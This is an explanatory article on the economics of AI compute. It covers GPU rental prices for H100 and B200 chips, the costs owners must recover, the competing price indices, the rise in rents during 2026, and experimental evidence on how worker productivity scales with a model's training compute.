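# How AI's economic value scales with compute, and how compute prices change over time

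## What is compute, what is its price, and what sets it?

Compute is the computation that AI chips carry out. Engineers measure it in operations (single multiplications or additions), while buyers and sellers measure it more loosely, in hours of a given chip's running time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do thousands of these operations at once, and most of those GPUs come from Nvidia. The two main Nvidia chips in the rental market are the H100, announced in 2022, and the larger B200, announced in 2024.

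AI companies use compute for training and inference. In training, chips process a vast amount of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until its predictions are good. In inference, chips run the finished model for users. A company pays for training before the model brings in any revenue, while the cost of inference grows with every question users ask. The same chips can usually do either job, so using them for one leaves less chip time for the other.

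### Who owns the chips and who rents them

The biggest users of compute are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in just the three months from July to September 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI.

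Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the compute they use. They rent from hyperscale clouds, the giant general-purpose data-centre businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from smaller GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which specialise in AI chips. Google also trains its own models and rents chips to its rivals. SpaceX, which runs its own AI business, rents chips to Anthropic, and by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had returned some and SpaceX had cut its rents (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports, citing brokers, that some developers that had rented too many servers were quietly looking for others to take them.

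### Five prices

People use "the price of AI" to mean at least five different numbers, which can move in opposite directions. In 2026, chip rents rose while the prices users pay for AI output fell sharply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, saw this as bad news for the industry's profits.

The purchase price is what an owner pays once for a chip. At the rents of early December 2026, a cloud provider could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Nine months is about 6,600 hours, and B200s then rented for about $7 to $9 an hour, depending on the index, so the chip itself would cost about $45,000 to $60,000.

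The rental price is the number of dollars a renter pays to use one chip of a named type for one hour (a chip-hour). It varies widely with the seller and the terms. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs found hyperscale clouds asking $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour on demand, while specialists offered H100s from $1.99 and a B200 for $6.79. Asking prices also overstate what renters pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. Contracts run from on-demand to five years, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also matches labs with clouds. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* produces a single figure by taking one price per provider per hour, averaging them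 with extra weight on the hyperscale clouds, and throwing out implausible jumps. Other firms use different methods, so two indices for the same chip can differ by a dollar or more.

The price per unit of computation is a chip's hourly rental price divided by the amount of computation it can do in an hour. This measure makes old and new chips comparable, and it is used commercially. In September 2026, the price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market began converting Chinese rental prices for Nvidia and Huawei chips into a price per standard unit, equal to one H100 (*Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"*, 2026).

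The token price is what a user pays a model's provider per million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* stood at $0.65 per million on 21 November 2026, down from $0.79 a week earlier. The index weights each model's price by its usage, so it falls when users switch to cheaper models, even if no provider has changed a price. The token price depends partly on chip rent. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the cost of a million tokens by multiplying the chip time they take by the rent. An H100 that rents for $3.08 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at 86 cents per million. If better software doubles the speed, the cost per token halves even if the rent stays the same. The paper also compared its estimates with 2024 prices for Meta's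 open Llama 3 models and found that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

The last price is the cost of a finished task, which is the token price times the number of tokens used, including those used in failed attempts. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and finishes a job in 200,000 tokens, while another costs $1 per million but takes three million. The job costs $2 with the first model and $3 with the second, despite the second's lower token price.

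### An H100 and a B200 compared

In late November 2026, an H100 rented for $3.08 an hour and a B200 for $7.21, according to Silicon Data's indices. The B200, the newer chip, costs more than twice as much per hour, but whether it costs more per unit of computation depends on how much more it computes in that hour.

Chipmakers rate a chip by the most operations it can perform per second, measured in petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second). Nvidia lists 36 petaFLOPS for a board of eight B200 chips working with 16-bit numbers, but that figure applies only when the chips can skip zeros in the data. Without this shortcut, the rating halves to 18 petaFLOPS for the board, or 2.25 per chip. The server maker Exxact lists the H100 chip at 2 petaFLOPS with the shortcut, which means 1 petaFLOPS without it.

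| | H100 | B200 | B200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $3.08 | $7.21 | 2.34 |
| Rated petaFLOPS (16-bit) | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Rent per petaFLOPS, per hour | $3.08 | $3.20 | 1.04 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 7.7 | 2.41 |
| Rent per terabyte per second, per hour | $0.96 | $0.94 | 0.97 |

The two chips cost nearly the same per unit of computation. At the rents of 21 November, $3.10 and $6.94, the amount of computation that costs $3.10 on the cheaper chip costs $3.08 on the other. They also cost nearly the same per unit of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory. Bandwidth matters because a chip generating text has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, and often spends more time waiting for them than calculating.

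Ratings give a chip's maximum speed, though, and real work can favour one chip heavily. Nvidia (2025) projected that on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters a B200 would produce 58 tokens a second and an H100 3.5. At the November rents, a million tokens of output would then cost about $35 on B200s and about $244 on H100s. This is a vendor's projection under conditions that favour the B200 (a huge model, long prompts and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token), so a sevenfold saving is unlikely on ordinary jobs. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. For models that tolerate the loss of precision, Nvidia rates the B200 at 9 petaFLOPS, four times its 16-bit figure. Rents are still roughly proportional to the 16-bit ratings, which suggests that many renters have smaller or less urgent work, for which an hour on an H100 is worth about two-fifths of an hour on a B200.

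### What the owner has to recover

Someone who buys a chip to rent it out has four main costs: interest, depreciation, power and hosting. Interest is the cost of the money tied up in the chip. Depreciation is the value the chip loses as it ages and better ones appear. Hosting covers the building, cooling, network and staff.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Dividing the costs by the number of chips a gigawatt can power gives a rough cost per chip-hour. An eight-chip B200 server draws at most 14.3 kilowatts, according to Nvidia, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. With a fifth more for cooling and electrical losses, a gigawatt supports about 466,000 chips. Writing off the $38 billion over five years then costs $1.86 per chip-hour, interest at 10%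 adds about $0.59, and running costs, including power, add $0.22. The total is about $2.70. If the chips are idle a fifth of the time, each hour sold must bring in about $3.35 to cover costs. The true figure may be lower, because the building will outlast several generations of chips and could be written off over more than five years.

At a rental price of $7.21, the owner has nearly $4 left even after subtracting the higher cost figure. Economists call this surplus scarcity rent, the part of a price above the cost of production that buyers pay because supply cannot expand quickly. The owner's costs also include some scarcity rent, because the price of the chip includes Nvidia's profit.

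An owner's revenue depends heavily on the length of the contract. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used company filings to calculate yearly revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, which by the arithmetic above is $8 to $10 per B200-hour. IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in over $20 million, and a few five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The build cost, spread over five years, is $8.6 million to $11.4 million, so the cheapest five-year contract barely covers it, while the short contracts bring in about four times as much as the build cost. Part of the gap comes from timing, since IREN signed its $9.7 million deal with Microsoft in 2025, before rents rose. The rest seems to arise because owners give up some of today's scarcity rent in exchange for protection against a slump.

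Rents could fall far in a slump. An owner who has bought a chip bears the interest and depreciation whether or not anyone rents it, and cannot store unsold hours to sell later. In a glut, the owner is therefore better off accepting any rent above the running cost than leaving the chip idle. On the figures above, that running cost is about 22 cents an hour.

### What the renter is willing to pay

Demand for compute is a derived demand, meaning it depends on what buyers can earn with the output, much as demand for farmland depends on the price of wheat.

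A company might rank its possible uses for a B200 chip by what each earns per hour after other expenses. Serving its best customers might earn $40, a coding assistant $15, an internal research project $8, and sorting old documents $4. At a rent of $7.21 an hour, the company would run only the first three. If the rent fell to $3.50, it would rent more chips and sort the documents too. Every renter makes a similar calculation, so when the number of chips is fixed, the rent settles near the value of the least valuable chip-hour used. The average chip-hour may be worth far more than the rent. A rent of $7.21 is therefore compatible with some uses that earn $40, but we can infer little from it about how many such uses exist.

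Long contracts make the opportunity cost of using a chip harder to see, but they don't remove it. A lab that locked in a low rent two years ago still gives up today's rent whenever it keeps a chip for a low-value use, provided it can sublet. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on language model pricing, points out that a buyer of tokens, by contrast, uses them up at the moment of inference and cannot resell them.

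A lab that rents chips to train next year's model is betting on future revenue, so demand for training compute can swing with revenue forecasts and with investors' willingness to fund labs.

### A model of the price

Two things decide how the rent responds when demand and supply change: how far each has moved, and how sensitive buyers are to price. Economists express the sensitivity as an elasticity of demand, written ε: the percentage by which the quantity of compute bought rises when its price falls by one percent. If ε is held constant, the demand for compute takes the form

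C = A · p^(−ε)

Here p is the price of compute relative to some reference price, A is the amount buyers would take at that reference price, and C is the amount available. In the short run C is fixed, because the chips that exist are the chips that exist, and the price has to adjust until buyers want exactly that much. Solving for the price gives

p = (A/C)^(1/ε)

Suppose that over some period A triples while C doubles. Demand has outgrown supply by a factor of 1.5, and the effect on the price depends on ε:

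| Elasticity ε | Price multiplies by | Total spending on compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | about 1.22 | about 2.45 |

When buyers have few alternatives (ε = 0.5), a moderate shortfall more than doubles the price, because only a steep rise persuades enough of them to give up their chips. When many uses are barely worth their cost (ε = 2), a small price increase is enough to end those uses. If C triples while A doubles, the price falls by 56% at ε = 0.5 and by 18% at ε = 2.

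*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens as electricity is traded, groups token buyers by how strongly their demand responds to price (its elasticity). Independent developers who are experimenting respond strongly, users of consumer chatbots moderately, and businesses that have built AI into their software rather little. Buyers that need answers continuously, for self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, hardly respond at all. As the last two groups account for more of demand, the paper argues, overall elasticity falls and supply shocks move prices further, as in electricity markets. The ranking is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than data, and it covers demand for tokens, which may differ from demand for the chip-hours used to produce them.

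*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats demand for a model's tokens as the product of several terms: the number of developers building on AI, the model's share of their business, its capability, and the number of tokens they use per unit of output, which depends on the price. More developers and more capable models raise A, while the response of token use to price belongs in ε.

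The value of compute and A grow by the same factor only when ε is 1. If better models made every chip-hour worth twice as much and C stayed fixed, the price would double whatever the value of ε, since each renter would pay twice as much for the same hour. In the formula, A would rise by a factor of 2^ε.

The formula leaves out the owner's costs, which matter a great deal over a few years. Rents far above $2.70 encourage building, which raises C, and rents below it stop new building. But new factories and data centres take years to build. Until they arrive, whether the price rises or falls depends on whether A or C grows faster, and the elasticity determines only how far it moves.

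## How have compute prices moved, from the long decline to the rise of 2026?

Computation got cheaper in almost every year of the computer age, though the pace varied a lot. Rents for AI chips also fell from late 2023 until October 2025, then began to rise.

### The long decline

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes the longest series of computing costs, built by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus calculated how many standardised operations per second the machines of each era could do, with a person calculating by hand as the baseline. He then estimated the cost of owning each machine, assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Dividing the cost by the operations gives an approximate rental price per unit of computation, though Nordhaus derived the rent from the purchase price and did not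 observe it in a market. This cost fell about ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2010.

Coyle and Hampton extended the work to 2022, using purchase prices. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they divided each chip's price at release by its score on standard tests. For GPUs, they divided the price by the rated number of operations per second. CPU costs fell more and more slowly, partly because of heat. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more, smaller transistors on a chip without using more power. After that, heat limited how fast a chip could run, so makers added more processing units to each chip, which helps only with work that can be split into parallel pieces. GPUs suit that kind of work, and their costs kept falling faster.

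Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, had already noticed the slowdown. The price of computing had been falling tenfold about every four years, but in recent data the same drop was taking closer to twelve. Grace used the theoretical performance of GPUs and benchmark results from the testing firm Passmark, and warned that the underlying price records were full of errors and contradictions. Coyle and Hampton later found almost the same rate for GPUs, which supports the slower estimate.

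For AI chips alone, the price decline has sped up again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, adjusted for inflation. That amount has grown by 49% a year on average since 2023, so the price per unit of performance has fallen by about a third a year. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

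| Series | What it prices | Period | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Use of a computer | 1990–2010 | 37% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, at purchase | 2000–2005 | 36% |
| | | 2005–2015 | 19% |
| | | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, at purchase | 2006–2015 | 28% |
| | | 2015–2022 | 17% |
| Grace | GPUs and benchmarked processors | Earlier decades | 44% |
| | | Years up to 2017 | 17% |
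| Epoch AI | AI chips, at purchase | Since 2023 | 33% |

(Coyle and Hampton print their rates as base-10 logarithms, so the figures in the paper look smaller than the ordinary percentages here.)

Compute prices had also risen before 2026 on one narrow measure. Coyle and Hampton used four CPU tests, and on the one that times single tasks involving decimal numbers, the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year after 2015. They suggest that demand from AI and similar heavy computing may have contributed, along with pandemic supply problems.

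Cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily lower rental prices. Coyle and Hampton tracked Amazon's hourly cloud prices in Britain, adjusted for machine performance. Those prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Renters seem to benefit more from hardware improvements when the owners have to compete harder for them.

### The shortage of 2023 and the fall that followed

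The H100 reached the market in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Cheah reports in *$2 H100s* that rents began at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8. Start-ups had raised billions of dollars to train their own models, and delivery could take six months or more. By the start of 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. In August 2024, renters who bid on a small number of chips for a few days or weeks could pay between $1 and $2.

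Cheah, who co-founded an inference company, attributes the collapse to several things happening at once. The delayed chips arrived. Meta and others released open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and many start-ups gave up on training their own models and adapted one of these instead. Adapting a model usually takes four servers or fewer, while training even a fairly small model from scratch takes sixteen or more. Cheah estimates that fewer than 50 teams in the world might still want a cluster of that size for training, and that there were more than 50 such clusters. The largest developers were also leaving the public clouds for their own data centres. Start-ups with long reservations they no longer needed offered the time for resale and accepted almost any price, because they had already paid for it.

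Few renters ever paid $8, though. The price history that SemiAnalysis publishes has separate columns for its composite index, which leans towards the posted prices of the big clouds, and for one-year contracts:

| Period | H100 composite index | H100 one-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
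| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The contract ranges cover the middle half of the market and typically assume the renter pays a quarter in advance. In late 2023 a one-year contract cost less than half the composite price. Some long contracts cost much more. Cheah describes providers pushing commitments of three to five years at over $4 an hour.

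Prices kept falling through 2025, but more slowly. Silicon Data's H100 index averaged $2.36 in June, down from $3.06 some months earlier, according to AI CERTs. Smaller cloud providers made most of the cuts. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged. The price of one-year H100 contracts reached its low of about $1.70 in October 2025.

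Most analysts expected H100 rents to fall further because Blackwell chips did the same work for much less, so H100s would have to get cheaper to keep their renters. Rents had been dropping by 40% a year or more when Cheah was writing, and investors thought the industry was heading for a glut. SemiAnalysis recalls financial analysts criticizing cloud companies that spread the cost of a chip over six years, on the grounds that no chip would earn a decent rent for that long.

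### The reversal

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% in five months to $2.35 an hour by March 2026, returning to its spring 2024 level. By then, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 older chips, a tiny cluster by industry standards, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on terms that let Amazon take them back. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

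B200 rents rose more steeply. Ornn, which runs a compute market, recorded a price of $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz, a venture investor. The B200's premium over the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, widened from $0.28 to $1.80. If those premiums date from the same weeks, the H200's price rose from about $2.03 to $3.15.

In March, a B200 cost only 14% more than an H200, though it does more than twice as many calculations per hour. Both prices then rose, the B200's faster. The gap between price and performance had to close somehow, which helps explain why analysts had wrongly forecast that the H200's price would fall.

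The rise was uneven. On Ornn's market the H100 reached $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. It may not have risen much afterwards, because an index of H100 transactions that EconoTimes cited in mid-October stood at $2.74. The B200 kept rising, and by early September it cost $6.38 on Ornn's index, nearly three times its March price. SemiAnalysis' index for the same chip had risen from $3.68 in April to $5.52. Digital Citizen reported that even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost more to rent in August than earlier in the year. Rents kept rising into October, but in November sellers began to report unsold servers and falling rates, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

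### Why rents rose

The most common explanation is agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. One such job can use far more tokens than a conversation. The timing of Anthropic's growth fits this explanation. SemiAnalysis notes that the company, whose Claude Code is the best-known product of this kind, nearly tripled its annualised revenue in about a quarter, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion, just as contract prices began to rise. SemiAnalysis argues that companies get back five to ten times what they spend on such tools, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. That multiple is much weaker evidence than the revenue, because it seems to rest largely on SemiAnalysis's own experience and the firm earns money in this market.

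Tunguz suggests, more specifically, that new models drive demand for new chips. Every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before a jump in B200 prices or at the same time, and models that handle longer documents need the extra memory of a Blackwell chip. But labs were releasing models so often that almost any price jump would have fallen near a release. Older chips also became more expensive, which the theory can't explain and which points to a general shortage of compute.

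Coding was only part of the growth in inference. Image and video generators, such as Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance, also used a lot of chip time early in the year, as did open-weight models, which companies often run on rented GPUs. SemiAnalysis lists both among the causes but doesn't say how much each contributed, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

Higher memory prices pushed up the rent on existing H100s by limiting the supply of new chips that would have competed with them. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for server memory in the first quarter of 2026 were four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters as a result. The effect on rents was indirect, because higher memory prices don't raise the cost of H100s already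 in data centres.

Long contracts made the shortage worse for everyone without one. Labs renewed H100 and H200 clusters they might otherwise have given up, and companies holding on-demand chips refused to release them. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays, in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. SiliconANGLE (2026), using Silicon Data's figures, reported that in April some buyers were paying more per hour for long contracts than for on-demand chips, to be sure of having them. All this leaves fewer chips on the open market, so newcomers have to outbid others for the few that remain. Market rents can then double while the average renter, protected by an older contract, pays only a little more.

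My reading of this evidence would be easy to overstate, because all of these forces arrived within a few months of each other.

Growing demand best explains why prices rose, since it alone explains why they rose together for chips of every age. The memory shortage and the long contracts help explain why the rise was so abrupt.

### Why the indices disagree

Around 1 December 2026, three indices gave quite different prices for an hour on a B200. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the Ornn and SemiAnalysis figures. The Silicon Data figure is from late November.

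| Index | What goes into it | B200, early September | B200, about 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Mostly posted prices, with extra weight on the big clouds | $5.52 | $6.62 |
| Silicon Data | Prices from many rental platforms, adjusted for differences between machines | – | $7.21 |
| Ornn | Completed trades | $6.38 | $8.92 |

Posted prices are easy to collect, but they move late. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider of on-demand chips usually sets a price and leaves it unchanged for months, while the share of its chips in use rises and falls. In a shortage, nobody may be able to rent a chip at the posted price. For example, in the H100 figures above, the composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose 38%.

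Ornn avoids this problem by using only completed trades, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, one of the company's backers. But its coverage is limited, because most rental business is done through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Trades on an open market may therefore reflect the most urgent buyers in a shortage and the most desperate sellers in a glut, which would explain why Ornn's B200 price was so low in March and so high in December. Digital Citizen cites other data in which the B200 cost just under $5 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August, a rise of less than a fifth.

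In mid-October, completed H100 trades came in below posted prices, as expected when renters can negotiate. B200 trades came in above posted prices, probably because the chip was scarcer and buyers were bidding above outdated list prices.

Contract prices are the best guide to what most renters pay, but they are the hardest to observe. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month for its one-year H100 figure and checks the answers against transactions. Its composite index includes survey data only for the H100, so the B200 figure in the table is based entirely on prices gathered from providers and marketplaces.

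Newer indices try to remove some of the ambiguity by pricing a narrower product. CF Benchmarks (2026) uses only on-demand H100 quotes from specialist clouds and excludes hyperscale ones. Platts, the S&P Global business that assesses oil and gas prices, began publishing 16 daily GPU prices on 1 December (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The prices cover four Nvidia chips, each both on demand and on interruptible terms, which let the provider take the chip back. Platts quotes each combination per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

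Price indexes for single chips leave out the premium for large clusters. Training a big model means splitting the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they need a very fast network, often InfiniBand. In 2024, when a single H100 cost about $2 an hour, Cheah expected big clusters to keep fetching $2.90 or more per chip, and at least one provider charged extra for InfiniBand. The gap looked much larger in 2026. SpaceX was charging $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips in large clusters before it cut the rate to about $11, according to Parekh. Part of that price may have been for flexibility, because customers could leave at ninety days' notice. SpaceX's pricing may also be an extreme case. Cape Fear Advisors cite an estimate by the bank HSBC that its deals with Anthropic and Google bring in $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, which is very roughly $4 to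 $13 per chip-hour.

### Did computation itself get dearer?

For renters who kept the same chip, the price per unit of computation rose by the same percentage as the rent, because the chip did no more work per hour than before. Renters who moved from H100s to B200s got more computation per hour, which is normally how renters benefit from better hardware.

In 2026 the benefit of switching to newer chips mostly disappeared. At Ornn's price in early March, a B200 cost $1.03 an hour per petaFLOPS of rated 16-bit speed, about half as much as an H200. By the start of December, the B200's cost had risen to $3.96. On Silicon Data's indices, a renter who switched from H100s in June 2025 to B200s in late November 2026 paid 36% more per petaFLOPS, $3.20 an hour instead of $2.36. On SemiAnalysis' composite indices, the same switch from October 2025 to December 2026 raised the cost by only 4%, from $2.84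 to $2.94.

Computation became somewhat more expensive for typical renters, and much more expensive for those who had rented B200s at the low prices of early 2026. The increase is larger when measured against the usual decline. If rents had followed Epoch AI's trend for chip purchases from June 2025, they would have fallen from $2.36 to about $1.35 by late November 2026, less than half of what renters were paying. Actual rents were still well below the $8 per petaFLOPS that the most desperate renters of H100s had paid in 2023.

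These figures use 16-bit ratings. The B200 computes faster with 4-bit numbers, so customers whose models can use them could have cut the cost of computation by moving to the newer chip, even though rents rose that year.

### What the rise did to depreciation

The depreciation an owner records each year depends on how long the owner expects the chip to earn money. Cheah puts the cost of buying and installing an H100 in 2024 at $50,000. An owner who writes that off over four years records a cost of $12,500 a year. Writing it off over six years lowers the annual cost to $8,333, which adds more than $4,000 a year to the reported profit on each chip.

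The right schedule depends on future rents. Suppose the chip is always in use and starts at $2.85 an hour. If the rent falls by 40% a year, the chip brings in about $54,000 in its first four years and only $5,000 in the next two, so it has little value left after year four. If the rent holds steady, those last two years bring in about $50,000, enough to cover the chip's purchase price again.

The events of 2026 favoured the longer schedule. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years before, so those chips had lost none of their earning power. Owners with short contracts gained most because they could raise their prices soonest, while those who had committed their chips for five years at 2025 rates had to wait to raise theirs.

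Stock-market investors were doubtful, at least at first. In the spring, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their range for the previous six to twelve months, even as rents climbed. Investors had some reason for caution, because old chips use more power and space per calculation than new ones, and renters give them up among the first when supply is plentiful. The A100 was still earning a good rent six years after its launch, but the market had two severe shortages in that time, and there may not be another during the life of a chip bought in 2026.

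## How does the value of AI work grow with the compute behind it?

The same chip can earn more each year because its owner or renter can load a better model onto it. Labs make better models partly by using more compute for training. This lowers the model's prediction error, which makes the model more capable, and users will pay more for an hour of a more capable model's work. Researchers know a lot about how compute lowers error, but much less about how lower error increases revenue.

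### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, over and over. Researchers call its prediction error the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss follows a power law:

L = k · T^(−a)

Here L is the loss, T is the training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a is about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A lab that moves from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one cuts the loss by 11%, and must then spend $1 billion to cut it by 11% again. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Later versions of the law include a minimum loss, because no amount of compute can make human writing fully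 predictable.

The returns to compute therefore diminish steeply, but predictably enough for labs to plan around. Users don't pay for lower loss itself, however, and the formula doesn't measure how much an 11% cut in loss is worth to them.

### Experiments with translators and consultants

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali directly measured how people's productivity varied with the training compute of the model they used. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, as a test of skill, and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models that Merali assigned at random. Translators earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for every text that a panel of three experienced translators graded at six or more out of seven, so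 they had reason to work quickly and well.

Using any model cut translators' average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. A model with ten times the training compute cut it by a further 12.3% and also improved the grades. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%.

For the second experiment, described in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers after screening out about 90% of applicants. They revised financial reports, analysed test results, assessed vendors' contracts and made slides, again with one of 13 models or none. They earned $15 for each finished task, or $30 if it was graded at least five out of seven.

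| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time per task, for ten times the compute | −12.3% | −6.3% (not statistically significant) |
| Quality, for ten times the compute | +0.18 standard deviations | No change |
| Earnings per minute with bonuses, for ten times the compute | +16.1% | – |
| Earnings per minute with bonuses, any model against none | – | +146% |

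In the 2025 study, access to a model was worth far more than upgrading to a better one. Access raised earnings, including bonuses, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Nearly all of the gain came from analysis and writing. On tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because participants could only exchange text with a chatbot and had to operate the other software themselves.

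Merali also estimated how much of the progress came from compute. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the same period, which at the measured rate explains 4.8 percentage points of that reduction. Merali credits the rest to better algorithms, better data and users' growing skill. The paper gives compute's share as 56% in some places and 58% in another, and 58% matches the arithmetic.

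Neither figure deserves much weight. If compute had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate as large as Merali's about three times in ten, so the data are compatible with compute explaining none of the improvement or all of it. The estimate also comes from comparing models by compute alone. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate probably attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms.

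The results on quality are firmer. Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of graders scored the results. Unaided people averaged 3.52 out of seven. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse. On short, self-contained tasks like these, users get much of a larger model's value only when they don't edit its work.

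Merali extends the 2025 results to the whole American economy and estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, up from 6.9% in the translation paper. Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labour's share of their cost (57%) and by an average productivity gain of 175%. The 175% assumes that the yearly 8% saving continues. Without further progress in models, the same calculation gives about 9%. No one seems to have repeated either experiment with 2026 models, which can use software themselves and work for hours at a time.

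These results are awkward for the price of compute because a tenfold increase in compute adds so little value. In the translation study, it raised translators' average earnings of $1.18 a minute by $0.19. At that rate, doubling a translator's earnings would take more than a million times the compute.

The return per chip-hour may be even worse, because larger models also take more chip time to run. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended that labs enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. Under that rule, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which needs roughly 3.2 times as much chip time per token. For the translators, a tenfold increase in compute saved about 50 seconds per text on top of the 187 that the average model already saved. That is about a quarter more benefit for about three times the chip time, so each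 chip-hour produces less than half as much value as before. Labs can soften this by training smaller models for longer, but using a large model for work that a small one already does fairly well is usually a waste of chips. A large model raises the value of a chip-hour mainly by doing work that the small one couldn't do at all.

### Why value can jump when ability creeps

Long jobs are the clearest case. Suppose a model is doing a job in which every step has the same chance of success and a single failure ruins the job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which falls to one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it falls to one half at about 693 steps. The improvement would be hard to notice on a single step, but it lets the model finish jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

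The price a buyer will pay can change even more abruptly. Suppose a 100-step job is worth $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and checking each attempt takes $30 worth of a person's time.

| Steps that succeed | Jobs that succeed | Value per attempt, after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | −$17 |
| 99% | 37% | $7 |
| 99.9% | 90% | $60 |
| 99.99% | 99% | $69 |

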